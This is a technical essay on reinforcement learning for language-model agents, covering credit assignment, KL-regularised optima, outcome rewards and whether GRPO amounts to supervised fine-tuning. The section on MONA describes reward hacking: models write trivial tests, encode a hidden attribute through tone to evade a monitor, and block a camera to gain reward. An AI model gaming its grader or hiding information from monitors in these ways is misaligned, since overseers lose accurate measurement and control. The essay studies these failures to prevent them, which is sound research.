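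Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text or texts. They call this distribution collapse and conclude that reinforcement learning is an inadequate framework for fine-tuning language models.

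As an example, take a question with two candidate answers, each of which the original model gives half of the time. The correct answer scores 1, the other scores 0, and β is 1. The formula gives the correct answer a probability of

0.5e / (0.5e + 0.5) = e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73.

A model can reach this figure by giving the correct answer more often.

The formula describes the best solution of the penalised problem, and actual training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a given KL distance. It suggests that the formal result does not cover such implicit limits, although the practical difference may be small. Versions of GRPO without a KL penalty have no prior in their objective.

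### Where the formula fails

Korbak and colleagues' formula is for a model that writes a complete text and receives no tool replies. Extending it to agents by multiplying the probability of each trajectory by exp(R(τ)/β) goes wrong when transitions are random, as Levine (2018) shows for decision processes in general in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

The bug example shows the problem even without a search. The bug is equally likely to be in either file, the reference policy patches each file half of the time, and β is 1. A pass multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, and a failure leaves it unchanged. All four probabilities are then divided by Z = (e + 1)/2 ≈ 1.86.

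| Bug in | Patch to | Result | Reference probability | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | File A | Pass | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| File A | File B | Fail | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| File B | File A | Fail | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| File B | File B | Pass | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The two passes together have a probability of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, as in the question with two answers. But no policy can succeed more than half of the time. If the model patches file A with probability p, it succeeds with probability

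0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Garrido-Merchán makes the same calculation for an agent that has to guess a coin flip without seeing the coin.

The reweighting makes neither patch more common but changes where the bug is. Among trajectories with a patch to file A, the bug is now in file A 73% of the time instead of 50%. To produce this distribution, the model would have to move the bug to the file it was about to patch. For the question with two answers, the model can match the reweighted distribution by changing its own behaviour, because the correct answer is the same in every episode.

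Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent controls the environment's dynamics as well as its own actions. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and search only among distributions that some policy can produce. The rearranged objective still holds for whole trajectories, but no policy can produce the reweighted distribution. In the example, β log Z is 0.62, while the best achievable value of the objective is 0.50. The difference of 0.12 is the KL divergence between the closest achievable distribution and the reweighted one. The penalised objective is sound and the policy gradient still applies to it, but the formula for its optimum is wrong.

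### The step-by-step solution

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, give the correct solution for an agent with tools. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

- Q(h, a) is the expected final reward if action a ends the episode, and otherwise Σ_o P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o);
- V(h) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a)/β);
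- π(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) · exp([Q(h, a) − V(h)]/β).

In the problem without a search, each patch has an expected reward of 0.5. Both get the same factor, exp(0.5), so the policy stays uniform. This is optimal because every policy has the same success rate and only the uniform one incurs no penalty.

The correct solution averages over the environment's randomness before taking the exponential, which gives exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65. The trajectory formula takes the exponential first and then averages, which gives (e + 1)/2 ≈ 1.86.

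In that problem, the trajectory formula overstates the success rate, but its action probabilities still give the right policy. They no longer do once the model can also search. Suppose the reference policy searches, patches A or patches B with equal probability, and patches at random after a search. Suppose also that the penalty is weaker, with β = 0.1. The table compares the action probabilities in the reweighted distribution with those in the correct solution.

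| | Trajectory formula | Step-by-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a search | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Probability of following the reply | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| Success rate in the reweighted distribution | above 0.99 | not applicable |
| Actual success rate of the policy | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Under the reference policy, attempts that begin with a search succeed half the time, as do immediate patches. The trajectory formula therefore leaves the probability of a search at one third, no matter how weak the penalty is. The step-by-step solution first computes how the improved policy will use the reply, which gives a search a value of 0.83 after the penalty, compared with 0.5 for an immediate patch.

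Levine also shows that the trajectory formula favours risky actions. Suppose a cautious patch always earns a partial score of 0.6, while a bold one earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The cautious patch is better on average, but with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the trajectory formula gives the bold patch a probability of 96%. This happens because the formula averages the exponentials of the rewards, and the bold patch's best outcome dominates that average. The correct solution gives the cautious patch a probability of 73%. If every patch either passes or fails, the formula cannot reverse the ranking of two final actions, since a higher chance of passing always means a larger weight.

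O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that this framework ignores the learner's uncertainty about the environment, a problem that holding the environment fixed does not solve. In their example, one action gives a reward of either 2 or −2, the same one in every episode, and the learner does not know which. Another action gives 1, and all the rest give slightly less than 1. Over many episodes, the best strategy is to try the unknown action once and then act on the result. If both possibilities are equally likely, the unknown action's expected reward is 0, so weights based on exponentiated expected rewards make it the least likely choice. The history MDP accounts for the value of a search within an episode, but not for the value of an experiment that improves later training.

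### Luck in the score

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides a return into the policy's average return, the effects of the agent's actions and the effects of the environment's random moves. This division helps explain why the policy gradient works with random replies and the exponential formula does not. In the bug example without a search, the average is 0.5, the choice of patch contributes nothing, and the environment's random moves contribute +0.5 or −0.5. These random contributions average out over many episodes in the policy gradient, but not inside an exponential.

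Training only on successful trajectories raises a similar issue. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies methods that discard failed trajectories and train the model to imitate the rest. Successful trajectories reflect both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, but imitation reproduces only the actions. In the bug example without a search, every trajectory in the filtered data passes the tests, but a model that imitates them still succeeds half the time.

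Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. At each state, the relative advantage of the imitating policy's next action equals the action-influence, which is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success probabilities to their mean. Suppose the search has returned "A" and the original policy picks one of the two files to patch at random. Patching file A succeeds with probability 0.9 and patching the other file succeeds with probability 0.1, so the action-influence is (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64. The imitating policy patches file A 90% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is 64% above the original 0.5. Without the search, the action-influence is zero and the policy does not change.

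This guarantee applies to pass-or-fail outcomes. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that imitating trajectories with a particular return can lead to arbitrarily bad actions in random environments, even with infinite data. In the two-patch example, a model trained only on attempts that scored 1 would learn to choose the bold patch every time, and its average score would fall from 0.55 under random choice to 0.5. Russo likewise warns that a threshold on the return can replace the true objective with a different one.

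### When the history determines the reply

The trajectory formula is exact if the history and the action determine every tool reply and the final score. Xiong and colleagues rely on this when they apply direct preference optimization to whole trajectories with tool calls. The probabilities of tool replies cancel in the ratio between the trained and reference policies, but random replies still leave the remainder that Rafailov and colleagues avoid by assuming deterministic transitions,

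Σₜ [V(hₜ₊₁) − E V(hₜ₊₁)],

where the expectation is over the possible replies. This is the luck in the replies, measured by how much each one changes the value of the history. It vanishes only when the replies do not change the value unpredictably.

Xiong and colleagues train agents to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The interpreter's output depends only on the code the agents write, so the remainder is zero. Their method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Xiong and colleagues caution that the same loss would be biased if the replies came from a person or another language model.

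For a coding agent, the formula is exact if each prompt always comes with the same program and the tools and tests are reliable. A model that had memorised the bug's location could then reach the 73% in the example without searching. If the same prompt comes with many programs whose bugs are in different files, the limit is again 50%.

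## Reward only at the end of the trajectory

A single score for a complete trajectory gives the policy gradient the right direction on average, but it does not show which actions earned the score. Working this out is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as episodes get longer because more irrelevant actions share each score.

### One score for every token

A terminal reward is a single score that arrives when the trajectory is complete. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as a reward function that equals the reward model's score if the next state ends the episode, and zero otherwise. In the history MDP this becomes

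r(hₜ, aₜ) = R(τ) if aₜ ends the episode, and 0 otherwise.

When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is the same from every step. If the baseline is also the same throughout the episode, as in GRPO, every token the model wrote gets the same advantage. With a critic, the advantages differ because the baseline is a separate prediction for each history.

### Ten steps, one of which matters

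Suppose an episode has ten steps, and at each one the model picks one of two options with equal probability. The episode scores 1 if the model picks the first option at step 3 and 0 otherwise, so the other nine choices have no effect. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5.

In this example, each step has its own weight, which raises the log-odds of the first option. At even odds, ∇ log π is +0.5 if the model picks the first option and −0.5 if it picks the second. The table compares the updates at steps 3 and 7 in the four equally likely cases.

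| Step 3 | Step 7 | Advantage | Update at step 3 | Update at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | First option | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First option | Second option | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second option | First option | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second option | Second option | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

In every episode, the update at step 3 moves the policy in the right direction. The updates at step 7 average to zero, because the expected score is the same whichever option the model picks there and ∇ log π averages to zero. But in any single episode, the update at step 7 is as large as the one at step 3.

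Averaging over N episodes reduces the noise at each irrelevant step to 0.25/√N. The combined noise from all nine irrelevant steps is √9 × 0.25/√N = 0.75/√N. With eight episodes this is 0.27, slightly more than the useful update of 0.25. To keep the same ratio of noise to useful update with more irrelevant steps, the trainer needs proportionally more episodes. In a language model all steps share the same weights, so noise from irrelevant steps can also disturb the relevant one.

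Exact values would remove the noise in this example. The value is 0.5 until step 3 and then 1 or 0 for the rest of the episode. If each step's advantage is the change in value it causes, step 3 receives +0.5 or −0.5 and every other step receives zero.

Real solutions to mathematics problems are similar. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated the chance of a correct answer before and after each reasoning step and found that most steps hardly changed it.

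### Re-running from intermediate points

VinePPO estimates these values by sampling. For each step of a training trajectory, it gives the current model the text so far, samples K new continuations, and averages their scores. The advantage of a step is the average after it minus the average before it, and all tokens in the step share this advantage. The extra continuations are used only to estimate values, and the model is not trained on them.

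The estimates are unbiased for any K but noisy when K is small. With the default of nine continuations, an estimate has a standard error of about 0.17 if the true value is 0.5. The noise disappears when the true value is 0 or 1, since all continuations then get the same score.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the mathematics data sets GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods they tried. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one.

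The two methods differed only in how they estimated values. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the estimates of PPO's critic against averages over 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text is less likely to resemble earlier training data.

The method assumes that the trainer can return to any intermediate state. For reasoning without tools, the trainer only has to re-enter the text. For a coding agent, it must also restore the files and running processes, and restoring the state of a website may be impossible. Restoring a snapshot keeps hidden facts, such as the location of a bug, the same across continuations. This does not bias the update, because the model still chooses its actions without access to those facts.

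### When tool replies separate the rollouts

GRPO uses the average reward of a group of rollouts to estimate the value of their shared prompt. When the model uses tools, those rollouts can soon reach very different states, and the average is then a poor estimate of each state's value.

Suppose half of a model's searches return a reply that identifies the fault, and the model then passes the tests 95% of the time. The other half return nothing useful, and the model then passes 5% of the time. The prompt's value is therefore 0.5. With this value as the baseline, actions after a helpful reply have an average advantage of +0.45, and actions after an unhelpful one have an average of −0.45, whatever the model does next.

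These averages add noise to the update but do not bias it. The mean squared advantage is 0.25 with the prompt baseline. With a separate baseline for each situation, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. The difference is the variance of the two situations' values, 0.45² = 0.2025.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, an algorithm that reduces this problem without a critic or extra rollouts.

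1. Sample a group of trajectories, eight in their experiments, from the same task and starting state.
2. Compute an advantage for each complete trajectory, as in GRPO.
3. Find identical environment states that occur in several trajectories, or several times in one trajectory, and collect the actions taken there.
4. Compute the discounted return that followed each of these actions, and subtract the average for that state. A version of the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation.
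5. Add this step advantage to the trajectory's advantage.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a page of search results in an online shop. In one trajectory the agent opens the wrong item, returns to the page, opens the right item and buys it. In another it goes to the next page and never finds the item. The discount is 0.95 per step, and the purchase comes one step after opening the right item, so the returns are 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 for opening the wrong item and 0 for going to the next page. The average is 0.60, so the step advantages without standardisation are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

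The agent recovered from its mistake and the order is correct, so choosing the wrong item still gets a positive advantage. This advantage differs from the one for choosing the right item only because of the discount.

GiGPO assumes that states recur and that the matched state contains everything relevant. When Feng and colleagues trained on ALFWorld's household tasks, more than 65% of states recurred. If no states recur, the step advantages are zero and the algorithm reduces to GRPO.

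A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with unstandardised GiGPO and 72.8% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, the success rates were 67.4% and 56.8%. The gains for a 7-billion-parameter model were similar, at 12.6 points on ALFWorld and 9.1 on WebShop. Grouping states and computing the step advantages added about half a second to a six-minute iteration.

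### Learned values and intermediate rewards

A critic that predicts one value per turn does not need resets or repeated states, because it can generalise between similar histories. Its usefulness depends on its accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested PPO with a critic against GRPO on ALFWorld. With the smaller model, PPO did much worse (54.4% against 72.8%), and with the larger one it did slightly better (80.4% against 77.6%).

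*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains critics on stored interactions and gives an extra reward of 1 for each completed subtask. The critic for actions learns to predict the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so credit can move backwards one step at a time. With Mistral-7B, the agent scored 75.2 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, against 65.1 for the best earlier method. The agent also learns from expert demonstrations and reads summaries instead of full histories, so the gain does not come from the critics alone. Imitating the demonstrations was enough to beat the earlier methods.

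Rewarding subtasks is an example of process supervision, which gives feedback on individual steps, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the result. In an early comparison, Lightman and colleagues had people check every reasoning step in mathematical solutions, trained a verifier on those judgments, and used it to select among a model's answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts this verifier's advantage over one trained on final answers at about 8%. Software can label steps more cheaply than people can. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses a verifier trained on final answers to estimate the chance of success after each step, and locates the first error from drops in this estimate.

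Extra rewards can change which policy is best. A safe form is the change in some function Φ of the history,

Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ),

which researchers call potential-based shaping. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the prompt. If Φ is zero whenever an episode ends, every trajectory from the same prompt gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

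If Φ is the exact value of each history, the shaped reward for an action is, on average, its advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any fixed policy can serve as step rewards without changing the best policy. They also show that action values can fail as step rewards. If every turn earned the current chance of success, an agent that had found a bug could collect 0.9 repeatedly by rereading the search result, whereas rereading would earn nothing if the rewards were advantages.

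The intermediate rewards used in practice are less exact. Chan and colleagues divide the final score among tokens according to the reward model's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different tokens. They found that training became faster and more stable. However, the tokens that influenced the reward model's calculation may not be the ones that made a good response more likely.

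Ma and colleagues have the agent review its whole trajectory and the outcome after each episode and estimate what percentage of the task it had completed at each step. They reward increases in this percentage and combine these rewards with GiGPO's advantages. On WebShop, the best success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 68.0% to 73.4%, but that of a 3-billion-parameter model stayed at 71.9%. Hindsight seems to improve such estimates, since asking GPT-5.1 to judge its progress while it was still shopping lowered its success rate from 42.8% to 36.3%.

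### A comparison from 2026

*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on one model, Qwen3-4B. Two of them, DAPO and GSPO, are variants of GRPO that still give each trajectory a single advantage. With PivoARL, the paper's own method, a model that fails identifies its earliest wrong turn and writes advice for itself, and the software restarts the episode from that turn. Of the original turns, only those before the error share the credit for a successful retry.

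The table gives first-attempt success rates in per cent. The last column is the average over seven sets of search questions with up to three attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Minesweeper | ScienceWorld | Average of the four | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.4 | 61.7 | 39.1 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 46.4 |
| DAPO | 82.0 | 64.1 | 46.0 | 83.5 | 68.9 | not given |
| GiGPO | 85.9 | 67.9 | 42.2 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 47.2 |
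| GSPO | 85.9 | 61.7 | 46.1 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| PivoARL | 89.8 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 98.4 | 75.8 | 56.9 |

GiGPO did better than GRPO on all four agent tasks, but DAPO and GSPO had similar or higher averages without dividing credit between steps. Other improvements to the algorithm can therefore produce much of the same gain over GRPO. On search questions GiGPO gained less than one point, perhaps because agents that write their own queries rarely reach identical states.

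PivoARL's results are better evidence that credit assignment helps. When Guo and colleagues let the wrong turns share the credit for a successful retry, success within three attempts fell from 78.1% to 54.6% on Minesweeper. The drop was much smaller on ALFWorld (94.5% to 91.8%) and ScienceWorld (100% to 95.9%). Like VinePPO, PivoARL needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. It also relies on the model to find its own mistake.

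### How much information an outcome contains

Jia and colleagues show that outcome labels contain enough information for efficient offline learning, where the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories with their total scores. Their procedure fits a reward for every step so that the rewards in each trajectory add up to its score, then passes the data to any algorithm that expects step rewards. In the ten-step example, the fitted rewards would show that only the choice at step 3 predicts the score.

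For n trajectories of H steps, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data does so. Learning from step labels also depends on C, so outcome labels cost at most a factor that grows polynomially with H.

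Errors in the fitted reward can cancel within a trajectory if the reward is too high early and too low later. If many trajectories pass through the same state, however, its different pasts occur with different futures, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in the total for another. If the total is right for every combination, the errors do no harm.

The result assumes that states are Markov, that one of the candidates is the true reward function, and that the data cover the policies of interest. Coverage is a serious obstacle for language models. Suppose the data for the ten-step example come from random choices, and the new policy always makes the same sequence of choices. If the state is just the step number, C is 2. If the state is the whole history, C is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is appended to the state, covering states essentially means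 covering whole trajectories, and the guarantee for step labels is then just as poor.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects its own data. They present an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best one after a number of episodes of the order of C_cov · H³/ε², apart from factors for the size of the function classes. This is within about a factor of H of a standard method with step rewards. The algorithm needs three assumptions:

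- The coverability C_cov is small, which means that a single distribution of data could cover every policy under consideration.
- The candidate functions include good approximations of the true rewards and the best policy's values.
- A further class of functions can represent the result of adding any candidate reward to the expected value of the next state.

The third assumption is unnecessary when transitions are deterministic, as in reasoning without tools. Each step's reward then equals the action's value minus the next state's value, so a set of candidate values is enough to predict the score of a complete trajectory.

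Without small coverability, learning from outcome labels can take far more episodes than learning from step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct problems with only two steps, known transitions and rewards that follow a simple formula with d parameters. A learner needs about d²/ε² episodes if it sees the reward at each step, but the number grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total. Each reward is easy to learn separately because of its structure, which the learner can't easily recover from the sum.

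They also show that fitting the step rewards before exploring can be a mistake, because an error in the fitted rewards can keep the learner from collecting the data that would correct it. Their algorithm therefore fits rewards and values together. These theorems do not cover GRPO or PPO, which explore only through the randomness of the current policy.

### When credit reaches the wrong strategy

Better credit assignment reinforces any early action that made a later score possible, including one that made the grader easier to fool. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, where the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return and no single step is enough.

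Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, stops passing credit between steps. A step lasts until the next reward or reply from the environment. The training objective for each step is

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero between steps. An agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

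In the bug example, a patch has an expected reward of 0.5 and a search has no immediate reward. Without approval, the model would learn to patch at random. If the overseer gives a search an approval above 0.5, the model learns to search first.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases, another model graded them for validity and correctness, and the first model then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

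In the loan-review task, the model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, such as by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

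An agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one block and then pushed both into the hole for double the reward. With MONA, it pushed in only one block, as intended.

The approval must not depend on what happens later. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the episode and scoring the decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this improved the frozen copy's decisions. VinePPO's step values come from similar continuations, so they would reward the same strategy.

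Agents trained with MONA nearly always earn less measured reward than those trained ordinarily, and they will not learn good strategies if the overseer cannot foresee their value. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

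### Episodes that reach a limit

A terminal reward is given when the episode ends, but some episodes run out of tokens or turns before the model has finished. In Chan and colleagues' definition, a full context window ends the episode just as a stop token does, so the grader scores whatever text is there. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, count an attempt as correct only if it reaches the answer within the token budget. Their reward is 1 for every token from that point on, so an agent that solves a problem after 400 of 1,000 tokens receives a total reward of about 600.

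A trainer has several options, which lead to different objectives.

| Treatment of an episode at the limit | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Score it as 0 | The chance of success within the limit |
| Grade the unfinished work | The quality of the work when the limit arrives |
| Leave it out of the update | The success rate among finished episodes |
| Use a critic's prediction as the score | An estimate of the score without the limit |

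A score of zero for an episode that hits the limit is appropriate if the same limit will apply when people use the model. But every token in the episode then gets a negative advantage, even if the approach was sound and needed only a little more time. The model may learn to stop early rather than work efficiently.

Leaving these episodes out avoids that penalty but creates another problem. Let P be the probability that an attempt passes and F the probability that it finishes. If the baseline is the average score of finished attempts, P/F, the expected update for a single prompt is

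∇P − (P/F) · ∇F = F · ∇(P/F).

Suppose 40% of attempts pass, 40% fail, and 20% reach the limit and are excluded. The pass rate among the remaining attempts is 50%. If half of the failures reached the limit instead, that rate would rise to 67% with no additional successes. Training therefore favours reaching the limit over giving a wrong answer. SWE-Master excluded episodes in which the container failed to start, which has no such effect because the model's behaviour does not determine which containers fail.

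## The argument that this training is supervised learning under another name

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict given texts by raising the log-probability of each token. The policy gradient also changes log-probabilities but weights each change by the advantage, and GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO therefore amounts to supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples of the model's own output. The paper is largely right about the form of the update, but that form supports weaker conclusions about the decision process than the paper suggests.

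### From concatenated tokens to fine-tuning

The argument concerns the token-level process for a single response and has four steps.

1. Each state is just the prompt followed by the model's own earlier actions, and every transition is deterministic.
2. The only reward comes at the end, and the algorithm splits it evenly over the tokens.
3. The problem is therefore a contextual bandit, with the complete response as its one action.
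4. The update therefore reduces to repeated fine-tuning on responses that a verifier has sorted into correct and incorrect ones.

For the last step, Samineni and colleagues simplify GRPO's objective. They drop the KL penalty and assume that all probability ratios stay inside the clipping range. If scores are 0 or 1, all correct responses to a question have the same advantage A⁺, and all incorrect ones have the same advantage A⁻. The gradient for one question is then proportional to

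A⁺ · Σ_correct (1/|y|) Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(token t) + A⁻ · Σ_incorrect (1/|y|) Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(token t),

where wₜ is the probability ratio and |y| is the length of the response. The left half is weighted fine-tuning on correct responses. The right half does the opposite for incorrect responses, because A⁻ is negative.

Samineni and colleagues compare GRPO with a method that gives correct responses a weight of +0.5 and incorrect responses a weight of −0.5. The method otherwise keeps most of GRPO. It samples five new responses per question from the current model, uses ratios and clipping, and skips questions whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. Filtered fine-tuning usually discards incorrect responses, but this version trains on them.

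They trained models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | GRPO | Fine-tuning on successes and failures | Fine-tuning on successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
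| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

Fine-tuning on successes and failures came within two points of GRPO on GSM8K but scored 5.5 points lower on Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B. When trained on failures alone, the two Qwen2.5 models scored 55.3% and 76.0% on GSM8K and zero on Countdown. Llama-3.2-1B scored zero on Countdown with every method.

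These results suggest that GRPO's exact weights matter little on simple tasks. The method that matched GRPO also uses failures and fresh samples, so the results do not show that training can do without either.

### When states contain more than actions

Without tools, the prompt and the model's tokens determine every later state, so choosing tokens one by one is equivalent to choosing a complete response. The same holds for any deterministic problem with a known start. In a maze without random events, the list of moves determines the position, yet finding a route is a standard reinforcement learning problem. The bandit description is correct in these cases, but it leaves out that many responses share a beginning.

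The equivalence fails when tool replies carry new information. If the agent in the bug example had to write its whole output, including the patch, before seeing any reply, it would succeed half the time, whether or not it searched. It succeeds 90% of the time because it can read the reply before it writes the patch.

We can still treat the problem as a bandit if each action is a full plan covering every possible reply, but the number of plans grows quickly. Three searches with two possible replies each can produce 2³ = 8 sequences of replies, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules for choosing between two patches afterwards. Each episode tests the chosen rule on only one of the eight sequences.

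A Python interpreter is an intermediate case. Its output follows from the code, so it would give no new information to a policy with unlimited computing power, but a real language model often cannot predict it.

The update has the same form whether or not the agent receives new information during a trajectory. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) applies GRPO to agents that use tools, with one reward per trajectory and a mask over the tool output, and the update is still a weighted sum of log-probability gradients. An update can therefore resemble fine-tuning even when the underlying problem is not a bandit.

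### Equal credit is a choice of algorithm

The decision process specifies only that a score arrives at the end. GRPO spreads that score evenly, but a critic or re-runs from intermediate points can assign credit unevenly in the same process. The choice made little difference on GSM8K, where Samineni and colleagues' two largest models scored 82.4% and 92.1% when trained with GRPO, and 81.9% and 91.8% when trained with PPO, which normally has a critic.

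They also object that equal credit ignores the return that follows each token, but that return is the same at every token when there is a single undiscounted score at the end. Equal credit biases the update only if the algorithm also divides by the length of the response.

### What the algebra establishes

Let P be the probability that the model passes on a given prompt, and let F be the average log-probability of passing trajectories from the current policy, which fine-tuning on successes increases. With the samples held fixed,

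∇P = E[R · ∇ log π(τ)] = P · E[∇ log π(τ) | pass],

∇F = E[∇ log π(τ) | pass] = ∇P / P.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives this derivation, which shows that one small step of fine-tuning on fresh successes has the same expected direction as the policy gradient. The result requires no failed samples and holds when tool replies are random. It would also hold for a robot or a game-playing program with a pass-or-fail score, so it is not specific to language models.

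The equality holds only at the policy that produced the samples. In Russo's version of the bug example, imitating the successes of a random choice after the reply "A" raises the pass rate to 82%. Further training on the same successes changes nothing. But the improved policy patches file A 90% of the time, so among new samples from it the share of successes that patch file A rises to

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.988,

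and a model that imitates them passes 89% of the time. Repeated sampling brings it close to the maximum of 90%.

The equality also holds only on average, while real updates use a few samples. Suppose the model uses two equivalent phrasings, and every attempt passes with either one. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, so the policy stays the same. Fine-tuning on successes shifts the policy toward whichever phrasing is overrepresented in the sample. These shifts average to zero, but they accumulate like a random walk and can eventually eliminate one phrasing.

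Failed answers also weaken the comparison with supervised learning. Training can raise the log-probability of a text only to 0, where the model gives it probability 1, but it can lower the log-probability of a failed answer without limit. The combined objective is therefore not the likelihood of any data set. Clipping and small steps limit how far each update lowers the log-probability of failed answers.

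### Training on successes alone

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the failures contribute. They used RAFT, which repeatedly samples responses and fine-tunes on the correct ones, and RAFT++, which adds probability ratios and clipping. Each iteration had 1,024 mathematics questions with four responses to each.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.3% across three benchmarks with RAFT, 56.1% with RAFT++ and 56.3% with GRPO, up from 23.6% before training. The model improved faster at first when trained on successes, but its outputs soon became less varied and GRPO overtook this method. The random drift described above is one possible cause.

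Training on failures can also do harm. Xiong, Yao and colleagues found that GRPO outperformed plain REINFORCE mainly because it ignores questions on which every response failed. Their version of REINFORCE scores each failure as −1 and has no baseline, so it lowers the probability of every sampled response to such a question.

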